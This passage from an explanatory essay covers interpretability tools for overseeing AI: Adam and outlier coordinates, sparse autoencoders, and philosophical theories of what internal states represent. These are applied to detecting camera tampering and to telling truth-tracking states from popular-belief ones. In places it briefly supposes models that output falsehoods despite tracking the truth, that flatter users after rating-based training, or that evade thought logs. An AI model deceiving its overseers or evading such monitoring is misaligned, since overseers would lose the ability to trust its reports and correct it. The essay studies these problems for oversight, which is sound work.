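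Later work has confirmed that Adam depends on the choice of coordinates. A follow-up forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this inside attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other positions. A head scores the relevance of one position to another by multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the results, as in the example with $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Rotating both lists the same way leaves every score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to do modular addition. The networks in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the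 same data in the same order, but one had rotated heads. When trained with Adam, they diverged at the first step, and their scoring matrices were 56% apart by the end. When trained with gradient descent, they differed only by rounding error. Two networks trained with Adam can therefore develop different internals because of a choice of coordinates that didn't affect the function they started with.

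This shows that Adam could produce outliers, but other parts of the network also matter. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, designed a variant called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient before Adam's calculation and rotates the result back. They combined it with two other changes. One was a single shared scale in the normalisation. The other was a modified *softmax*, the function that turns a head's scores into proportions. Ordinary softmax makes the proportions add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant, while the modified version lets it attend to nothing. They got these results with a model of about 130 million parameters:

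| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Softmax | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | shared | modified | 140 |
| Gradient descent, no momentum | shared | modified | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | ordinary | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 |

Changing the optimiser removed the outliers only when the other two changes were in place. Gradient descent needed eight times as much training and still predicted text noticeably worse, while OrthoAdam performed about as well as Adam.

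Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion at a larger scale. They used Muon, an optimiser that adjusts a whole matrix of weights together and, unlike Adam, doesn't favour particular coordinates. Muon alone left outliers, but after adding a shared normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix next to the word embeddings (the vectors that first represent the words), they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without outliers appearing. In shorter runs, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04 with the full method and 1,818.56 with Adam.

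*DGA-Muon* (2026) lists Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek among the families of large models whose developers have since adopted Muon. Findings about the coordinates of older, Adam-trained models may not hold for these models, but the results of Park and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the outliers have gone.

### Do the outliers do anything?

Researchers disagree about whether the outliers are accidents of training. *S2D* (2026) holds that their extreme size comes mainly from the optimiser, although the directions themselves may encode something meaningful. But *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few outlier dimensions after training significantly disrupted the performance of BERT, an early language model, even though this altered less than 0.0001% of its parameters.

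*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) proposes that networks use outlier coordinates to control the size of the other coordinates after normalisation. Normalisation divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. The vector $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ passes through unchanged, but in $(1, 1, 1, 9)$ each 1 becomes about 0.22. The paper reports persistent outlier coordinates in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. Training a smaller model failed when its activations were capped at 100, and removing the normalisation got rid of most of the outliers but made the model considerably worse. Giving the network a separate way to rescale its activations greatly reduced the outliers and slightly improved performance.

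These findings are more compatible than the word "artefact" suggests. A network can come to rely on outliers for rescaling even if the optimiser aligned them with single coordinates, and a network that can rescale another way can do without them. In either case, outliers make poor records, because a record has to change with the fact it records, and Qiu and colleagues found that these coordinates are large for almost every input. A coordinate can therefore be special because of how training works, and important to the network's performance, while giving an overseer almost no information about the scene in front of the camera.

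### Neurons, flat subspaces and curved ones

If the features of the residual stream do not line up with its coordinates, they must be represented some other way. There are three main hypotheses about how a network might encode a property, each broader than the one before. It might use a single neuron. It might use a *linear subspace*, which is a line, a plane or a flat space of more dimensions, so that weighted sums can extract the property. Or it might use an arbitrary nonlinear subspace, such as a curved surface, which only a nonlinear function can pick out. A single neuron is a special case of a line, so finding a neuron that encodes the property is compatible with all three hypotheses.

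The single-neuron hypothesis has the least support. Researchers initially hoped that neurons would be the basic units, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts, but many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. The architecture also gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to match properties, since a rotation would change which property each coordinate goes with. The linear hypothesis avoids this problem because a flat subspace stays flat under any linear change of coordinates.

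Much of the evidence for linear subspaces comes from probes. Leask and colleagues cite work in which linear probes predicted places and dates from a language model's activations. But a property may need more than one direction. They also cite a finding that part of the activations for weekday names in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, forms a cycle. Imagine the seven days evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. A linear probe can pick out Monday, because the first coordinate of every other day is at most about 0.62. But no single direction can put the days in their cyclic order, because positions along a line don't loop back to the start, so the natural unit here is the plane that contains the circle.

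Evidence that a network encodes a property in an arbitrary nonlinear subspace is too easy to find. The two neurons that were equal whenever someone tampered with the camera encoded the tampering nonlinearly, and real networks may well contain such codes. But a complicated enough function can also extract from a photograph's pixels the information that there is a dog in it. If every function is allowed, almost any property that depends on the input is "encoded" before the network processes it. Similarly, a theorem about causal tests shows that unrestricted functions can match whole algorithms to nearly any network.

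The linear hypothesis is therefore the most useful of the three for guiding a search, even if it doesn't hold for every feature. But a space of 512 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which of them the network uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

One popular way to narrow the choice starts from the *superposition hypothesis*. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if only a few are present at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

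$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. Most of the amounts $a_j$ are zero for any particular input.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small separate network that learns such a list of directions from a large collection of activation vectors. Its encoder computes an amount $z_j$ for each entry in the list, and its decoder multiplies each amount by a learned direction $d_j$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Researchers call the entries *latents*. In the standard version, training minimises

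$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

so the SAE pays for inaccurate reconstruction and also for using large or numerous latents. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The second term is needed because accurate reconstruction alone doesn't determine a unique description. Suppose three directions in a plane, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, each have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so the vector $2f_1$ can also be written as $3f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, and both descriptions are exact. The sparsity term selects the first because its coefficients add up to 2 rather than 5. The SAE's designers chose this criterion. It identifies the network's own features only if the network combines a few features at a time and the sparsest description is the one the network uses.

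Leask and colleagues illustrate how a sparser description of a network's activations may not reflect how the network encodes information. In their example, a network encodes three colours and three shapes separately. A small sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. The larger SAE gives a sparser description but doesn't represent colour and shape separately, as the network does.

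### Testing for the true units

Researchers had hoped that a big enough SAE would find a unique, complete list of indivisible features, which Leask and colleagues call *canonical* units. They tested for completeness by *stitching*, or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it worsens the reconstruction, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the latent should replace an old one.

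The experiments used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768. The larger SAEs contained latents of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Some latents in a larger SAE also closely resembled several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To see whether such latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained *meta-SAEs*, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. A meta-SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts were similar to latents in smaller SAEs, which suggests that larger SAEs partly recombine the latents of smaller ones.

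The stitching result is strong evidence that any particular small SAE is incomplete, but some larger SAE might still be complete. The combinations make this less plausible, because adding latents merges previously separate properties as well as supplying missing information. The meta-SAE result calls for more caution, because a meta-SAE has its own preference for sparsity and can split a direction into meaningful parts even if the network never computes with them. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist.

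Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether the usual tests show when an SAE has found real features. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and others rare, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, which allows a fixed number of latents per input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and one of the others recovered only three of the 3,200 features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations accurately while finding almost none of the right directions, although how many it finds depends heavily on its design.

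With a real language model nobody knows the true features, so they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which random numbers fixed part of the SAE in advance. These baselines scored almost as well:

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well a short description predicts when a latent is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a known concept from few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
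| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the baselines was less random than its name suggests. It could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. As Korznikov and colleagues conclude, the comparison shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. It doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

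### Better units, or units for a purpose

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers have accumulated tests without first deciding what the units are for. They propose that the units should match the concepts someone wants to explain. Each concept should have exactly one unit, no unit should mix several concepts, every unit should have some use, and only a few units should be active on any input.

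They also point out that averaging over all latents can hide problems in the ones that matter most. In the SAEs they studied, each with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another.

Whether a unit mixes several concepts depends on how finely one divides the concepts, and Zhang and Wang say the division must be fixed beforehand. Two people with different purposes could each satisfy all the proposal's criteria with different units. Meeting the criteria also doesn't show that later layers use those units.

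For many purposes, an overseer may not need canonical units. Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may be useful even if they don't find such units, and suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. For example, an overseer who wants to detect blue squares can use one "blue square" latent or a pair of latents for "blue" and "square". If both methods keep working when the lighting changes, it doesn't matter for this purpose which of them matches the network's own organisation.

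An overseer needs evidence that a latent is reliable, and an easily understood latent may not be. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took texts that activated a latent, had a language model write similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity by counting how often it responded to the new texts. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges found most of the missed texts indistinguishable from those that had activated the latent. SAE latents may be less sensitive overall than these figures suggest, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the original texts were shortened. Sensitivity also fell on average as SAEs got wider, so widening an SAE to add missing latents can make the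 existing ones less reliable.

A latent labelled "tampering" could therefore be active only in cases of tampering and still miss many of them. An overseer would have good reason to send someone to check the vault when the latent is active, but its inactivity would be much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since the latent might not respond to this kind of tampering, or the SAE might have no latent for it. An overseer who already knows what to look for can train a probe on examples of tampering and measure how many it misses. SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label, but missing latents also matter most there, because the overseer has no examples that would reveal the gaps.

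## What an internal state is about

An overseer who finds a latent that responds to covered lenses still has to decide whether it represents "tampering" or "looks suspicious to a person". Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

### Three levels of representation

*Use and usability* sorts the ways researchers talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also matter to the system's goals or come in a form that later processing could read. At Level 3, the system must use the information.

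Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Some neurons track single dots and others track clusters. Information from any of these neurons might help with the judgement, so they all count as representing direction at the first two levels. At Level 3, only the neurons that contribute to the judgement count.

Correlation alone can't show that an internal state is wrong about something. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach left for a cup that is on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where the cup is, but their visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so Level 1 gives no grounds for calling this a misrepresentation.

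Correlation doesn't determine a single content either. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The activity of such a neuron correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture, and at Level 1 it represents all of them.

Sometimes a better probe cannot help. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes experiments in which language models read sequences from 40 artificial processes that move between hidden states and emit symbols. An ideal observer would assign a probability to each hidden state and use them to predict the next symbol. The experiments tested whether the models' activations contained the hidden-state probabilities or only the predictions.

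A simplified process shows why a probe may be unable to tell. Suppose there are two hidden states, and the first emits the symbol "a" 90% of the time and the second 20%. If the observer gives the first state probability $p$, the prediction for "a" is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

Multiplying the output of a linear probe for $p$ by 0.7 and adding 0.2 gives a linear probe for the prediction, so both probes succeed or both fail. If there is a third hidden state that also emits "a" 20% of the time, an observer split evenly between the first state and either of the others predicts "a" with probability 0.55. The prediction then no longer determines everything the observer believes, so a probe might find information about those beliefs beyond the prediction. In the experiments, the extra information that probes found matched the amount theoretically possible across the 40 processes. For one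 process, Mess3, that amount was zero, and the probes found none.

At Level 2, a state can be wrong only relative to a task the researcher has assumed. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. *Use and usability* supposes, for the sake of argument, that outlets and faces produce the same activity in a brain area that responds to faces. The area's response to an outlet is a mistake if its task is to find other people, but correct if its task is to find anything arranged like a face. Nothing at Level 2 determines which description of the task is right.

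Evidence of how a system actually uses an internal state narrows down what the state represents, but may still leave several possibilities. A part of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the frog's strike at prey. Researchers have known this for decades and still disagree about whether the response represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Interventions on a network can likewise show what a state does without settling what it represents.

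### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the difficulty about error to argue against theories that equate content with correlation. His argument applies to faces and outlets as follows.

1. Assume that a state represents whatever reliably triggers it.
2. Faces reliably trigger a certain state, and so do outlets that look like faces.
3. The state therefore represents "face or face-like outlet".
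4. That description is true of such an outlet, so the state is correct when one triggers it.
5. Any other reliable trigger joins the description in the same way, so no reliable trigger ever makes the state wrong.
6. But people do mistake outlets for faces, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is an "or" statement. One could accept step 5 and deny that the state is ever mistaken about outlets, but then a "false alarm" would be only a mismatch between the state and what the overseer wanted to know, not an error by the network.

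Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE latent in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that other bridges can activate it too. The latent may represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes activate by mistake, or it may represent a looser category and always activate correctly. We can't tell which from a list of everything that activates the latent alone, because the list fits both interpretations.

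To make room for error, a theory has to pick out some of a state's triggers as the ones that count.

### Normal conditions, selection and success

In Fred Dretske's theory, the information a state carries fixes what it represents, but only under certain conditions. In the version that fits networks best, those are the conditions during learning. If a child learned to recognise faces where there were no electrical outlets, the internal state that responds to them represents faces, and a later response to an outlet is an error. Fodor objected that an outlet would also have triggered the state during learning if one had been there, and it is hard to see why the chance absence of outlets should determine what the state means.

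A network's training data is the natural counterpart of the learning period, but the contents an overseer most needs to tell apart often occur together in that data, as "dog" and "fluffy" did for the image classifier. It is also unclear where a language model's normal conditions end. Its developers train it on a large part of the internet and then on conversations, and users give it prompts unlike either.

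In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on its function. A heart thumps as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive. Similarly, a state represents whatever had to be present for the behaviour it guided to be useful. Striking at small dark things helped ancestral frogs only when those things were food, so the state that triggers a frog's strike represents food, and a strike at a piece of cardboard is an error.

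This theory helps an overseer somewhat with the vault. The predictor's training rewarded it for outputting accurate footage. Tracking a hand over the lens would have helped with that, while tracking what a person would think of the footage would not have helped directly. So if a direction responds to covered lenses, the training history supports reading it as "tampering" more than as "looks suspicious to a person". But it supports "a flat object close to the lens" at least as well as "tampering", and a direction with that narrower content would miss an attack on the camera's software. Selection favours whatever helped, and when two properties always occurred together, both descriptions explain the help equally well. The continuing disagreement over the frog has the same source.

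In Nicholas Shea's theory, what a state represents helps explain a system's success. Success means achieving outcomes that the system reaches reliably in varied circumstances and that some process, such as evolution or learning from feedback, has stabilised. A state represents a condition if the state's correlation with that condition, or a match between their structures, explains how the system achieves those outcomes. For example, if a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by many different routes, it is easier to explain its success by saying that it represents the feeder's location than by describing the nerves and muscles involved in each route.

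A network that plays the board game Othello fits this theory well. Researchers trained it on transcripts of moves, without the rules or any description of the board. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that 99.99% of its moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it on data that omitted a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range of games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. Other work found that probes could decode which pieces were on which squares. Whether a move is legal depends on the arrangement of the pieces, so a state that matches the arrangement explains the network's success. A correlation with something irrelevant to legality, such as an opening's popularity among human players, would not explain it.

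Yetman doubts that content should depend on success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that the information in a state enable robust behaviour related to what the state represents, and that the state help cause that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed. This matters for dishonest systems, because if a model used a truth-tracking state to output falsehoods, a theory that measured success by correct answers might not count the state as representing the truth. Shea could answer that training had stabilised deception, and that tracking the truth explains why it succeeds.

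That answer requires specifying what the system succeeds at, which is harder for a language model than for an Othello player. In its main phase of training, a language model gets better at predicting the next word. Information about what is true helps it predict a chemistry textbook, but information about what people believe helps more with an argument between strangers. Training could have produced a given state because it carries either kind of information.

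### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Millikan's and Shea's theories can apply to training, even though training usually adjusts a single network a little at a time, whereas evolution keeps some individuals and discards others. The theories require only a process in which a state's effects help to explain why it is there. Training meets this condition whenever it strengthens a state because the state reduced the loss.

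Some things that training produces don't meet the condition. In the residual stream, for example, large values tend to line up with single coordinates. This alignment seems to have been a side effect of the optimiser, like the thump of a heart, even if the network used the large values themselves. An overseer who wants to base a state's content on selection therefore needs evidence that the state both arose and helped during training.

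Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a language model only to predict text does not rule out its having anything like beliefs. Some critics think it does, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means a system uses to meet it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A network might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction.

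The reply allows for internal states that track truth, but also for states that track something else. After learning to predict text, many models go through a second phase in which people rate their answers and training favours the answers rated highly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such methods as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. Chalmers points out that raters in this phase often prefer true answers. However, raters cannot reward an answer for being true if they believe it is false. This phase could therefore change what a direction tracks.

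Letting history fix content also has a practical drawback, because an overseer who has the weights but not the training records may lack some of the facts that determine what the states are about. Two networks with identical weights behave identically, but on a theory like Millikan's they could differ in content if training had shaped one and, however improbably, chance had assembled the other.

### Truth and popular belief

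Suppose an overseer has 1,000 statements and knows which are true. Popular belief is right about 950 of them. The other 50 include common misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, and truths that most people reject. A probe has found a state that seems to mark statements as true or false. If the state tracks only popular belief, it will be right about the 950 and wrong about the other 50, for a score of 95%.

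A state that tracks the truth imperfectly can score lower. Suppose that it errs on 6% of statements of both kinds. It is then right about 893 of the 950 and 47 of the 50, which makes 94%. The ranking also depends on who supplied the labels:

| What the state tracks | Right about the 950 | Right about the 50 | Score with correct labels | Score if the labellers share the popular beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
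| Popular belief | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Truth | 950 | 50 | 100% | 95% |
| Truth, with 6% errors | 893 | 47 | 94% | 89.6% |

When the labels repeat popular mistakes, the state that tracks popular belief gets a perfect score because it matches those mistakes. The human simulator could have the lower loss for the same reason.

Only the 50 disputed statements can separate truth from popular belief, and a small random sample can miss them all. This happens about 35% of the time with a sample of 20 statements and about 7% of the time with a sample of 50. If a sample includes just one, a wrong answer on it looks like ordinary noise. An overseer should therefore seek out disputed statements and report the score on them separately.

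High scores of this kind are common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy, using activations from the twelfth layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The test statements were unambiguous truths and lies, which makes the labels trustworthy. But people rarely disagree about such statements, so the test provides little evidence about whether the state tracks truth or general acceptance.

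### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state in a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to some degree, and the better it meets all of them, the more useful it is to describe it as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human belief work badly on language models. An economist can measure someone's confidence by offering bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no use for money.

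*Accuracy* requires that the state usually be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a developer could feed a model misleading data, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

A state that tracks popular belief scores 95% on the 1,000 statements, which meets this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein expect such coincidences, because tests of accuracy have to use settled facts. Researchers can't include "humans have free will", for instance, even if they want to know what a model's states indicate about it. Settled facts also tend to be widely believed, accepted by scientists and easy to check online. A probe can even respond to a sentence's wording. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein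 examined probes that had scored over 80% on common facts in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

*Coherence* requires a state to treat logically related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and rewording a statement should not change how it is marked. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one.

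Herrmann and Levinstein include "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that can pass tests of coherence. Whether it passes depends on exactly what the state tracks. Suppose one person believes both $A$ and $B$, a second believes $A$ but not $B$, and a third believes $B$ but not $A$. A state that followed the majority would mark $A$ as true, $B$ as true and "$A$ and $B$" as false, which is incoherent. But a state that tracked the *share* of believers would assign 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and it would assign 1 to "$A$ or $B$". These numbers obey the laws of probability:

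$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.$$

If each person has a complete and consistent set of beliefs, the shares of people who hold each belief always meet the conditions for coherence. A coherence test can therefore rule out a state that follows the majority and still pass one that measures how popular a belief is.

Real models are only roughly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence by its formal standard, and recommends studying departures from coherence rather than giving up the framework. Approximate coherence makes the example harder to resolve, because an overseer who sees a few violations cannot tell whether the state follows majority opinion or tracks the truth with some noise.

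*Uniformity* requires that a single way of reading the state work in every domain. A direction that meant "true" for statements about cities and "false" for statements about numbers would fail, even if someone could correct for the switch. A state that tracks popular belief can pass, because people have opinions in every domain, but its accuracy may vary between domains. Suppose half of the 1,000 statements are about geography and half about medicine, and that 5 of the disputed ones are about geography and 45 about medicine. The state would be 99% accurate on geography and 91% accurate on medicine. An overseer could easily mistake the public's weaker knowledge of medicine for the model's.

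*Use* requires the model to rely on the state to determine its output, as a person relies on a belief. A state that tracks popular belief may pass this test too, since it helps predict what people write. To distinguish it from one that tracks truth, a researcher would have to compare how the state contributes in different contexts. On a disputed statement about medicine, a state that tracks truth should help the model continue a textbook, while one that tracks popular belief should help it continue a conversation between laypeople.

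Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across domains. They conclude that some standard philosophical accounts of belief would support attributing beliefs to such models. A state that tracked general acceptance could produce much the same pattern, so the strength of the evidence that these states track truth depends on how many test statements were true but not generally accepted, or generally accepted but false.

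Disputed statements are only useful if the overseer knows the answers. In the vault, the counterpart of the 50 is tampering that fools a person who watches the footage. An overseer can create some of these cases by placing a convincing photograph in front of the lens and labelling the scene by what they did rather than how it looks. These cases would separate tampering from what an ordinary viewer would believe, but not from what someone who knew about the photograph would believe.

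### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use of internal states, which he calls *thought logging*. A thought logger would take in the facts about a system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and output a running list of the system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log could also give the system's reason for each entry or the mechanism behind it.

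A list of active concepts would be much less informative. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition, such as "there will be a war", is not enough, because an overseer also needs to know whether the system expects the war or is trying to bring it about.

No existing method produces such a log. An ordinary probe tests for one proposition, which someone has to think of first. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made some progress by training separate probes for names and countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can output "Greg lives in Italy". SAEs can find concepts but don't show how the concepts combine. A reasoning model's written chain of thought already consists of propositions, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate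 account of what led to the answer.

The log would also have to be finite, but anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably committed to "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and to infinitely many other statements of that form. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important entries.

A thought logger would need a theory of content to translate facts about a computation into sentences an overseer can read. In the example of the 1,000 statements, the same activations could be logged as "judges that this is true" or "judges that most people accept this". No amount of data about the 950 undisputed statements would help the logger choose between these entries.

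Chalmers groups theories of what a state is about by whether they rely on information, meaning what causes the state, or on use, meaning what the state then does. Theories based on information work fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, which don't cause states the way a face does. Theories based on use handle these concepts better but often don't settle which of several contents a state has. Chalmers reports that theorists increasingly combine the two approaches, and that no theory is yet close to complete. He hopes for partial theories that cover particular systems or attitudes, and thinks work on AI may improve theories of content.

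A log entry that attributes a belief to a model can imply behavior that the model doesn't show. In one experiment, researchers altered a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change went beyond a single phrase. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not supply the Eiffel Tower. An overseer relying on the entry "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would therefore predict the travel advice correctly but get the second prompt's completion wrong.

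Content may also depend on facts outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and an exact duplicate on that planet both use the word "water", but they refer to different substances. If the same holds for networks, a logger with access only to activations will sometimes lack the facts needed to identify their content. Chalmers suggests giving the logger information about the network's surroundings, or settling for vaguer entries such as "the clear liquid around here".

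Chalmers broadens the notion of belief to avoid a dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs, which many people deny, often because they think belief requires a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature and has a target for it, and this description is useful even if the thermostat has no mind. He doesn't claim that a log of such states would guarantee safety, and he expects that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it.

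### How much depends on the interpreter

On all of these theories, certain facts give a state its content whether or not anyone interprets it. Another tradition starts from the interpreter. Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, and argued that the interpreter has to begin by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things. David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, including internal ones, but kept a similar assumption. On the strongest versions of this view, what someone believes is just what the best interpretation attributes to them.

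Some such assumption seems unavoidable. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour can look rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. A model that outputs falsehoods about geography might have false beliefs and aim to be accurate, or have true beliefs and aim to mislead people. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter needs a standard for how beliefs, aims and actions ought to fit together, even though no person or model fully meets it.

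Although the interpreter chooses the framework, a standard of this kind can still produce predictions that fail if the framework doesn't fit the model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a model's belief about a question as a single hidden number. If that description is apt, the number should be enough to predict, with reasonable accuracy, how the model responds to a range of different questions. If the responses are inconsistent with one another, no single number will predict them all. The paper applies this test to screening for kidney disease, forecasts of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players conceal their roles.

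Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about what maps and models represent. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant applies it to language models, favouring the view that norms of appropriate use determine what a map or model represents. A map represents Lisbon because its makers and users accept it as a map for Lisbon, and it can still be inaccurate. If resemblance determined what a map represents, a bad map of a city would not be a map of that city. If the user's intentions determined it, someone who tried to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon would turn it into a map of Brussels. Ruyant concludes that, on the view based on norms, a language model directly represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined, rather than the world.

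An overseer's records fit this account well. *Use and usability* allows for users outside a system, who may give a state a different content from the one it has inside the system. A baby's distress leads to crying, and for the parents the same state indicates that the baby needs help. Similarly, an overseer could adopt a direction in the predictor as a tampering alarm and set a norm for reading it, even if the network uses the direction only to detect flat objects near the lens. The overseer could rightly call it a tampering alarm if it responded to every kind of tampering that mattered.

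But the overseer's decision cannot make the direction respond to an attack on the camera's software. The overseer's name for a direction is also a poor guide to what the network will do. If the later layers use the direction as a sign of a flat object, pushing along it will change the predicted footage as a flat object would, whatever the overseer calls it.

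## Whether causal tests single out one description

An overseer can give a direction any name without changing what happens when someone shifts the network's activations along it. Interventions therefore look like a good way to choose between descriptions, since the right description should predict the effect of every change to the network, and a wrong one should eventually make a false prediction. Philosophers argued over a similar idea long before anyone tried it on neural networks.

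### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps through a limited set of states. One such machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical condition never repeats, so its conditions at four successive moments can be labeled $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$. If "state A" is defined as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "state B" as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. John Searle similarly suggested that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall behind him matched the structure of the word processor WordStar. If any mapping is allowed, we learn nothing about an object from the claim that it runs a program.

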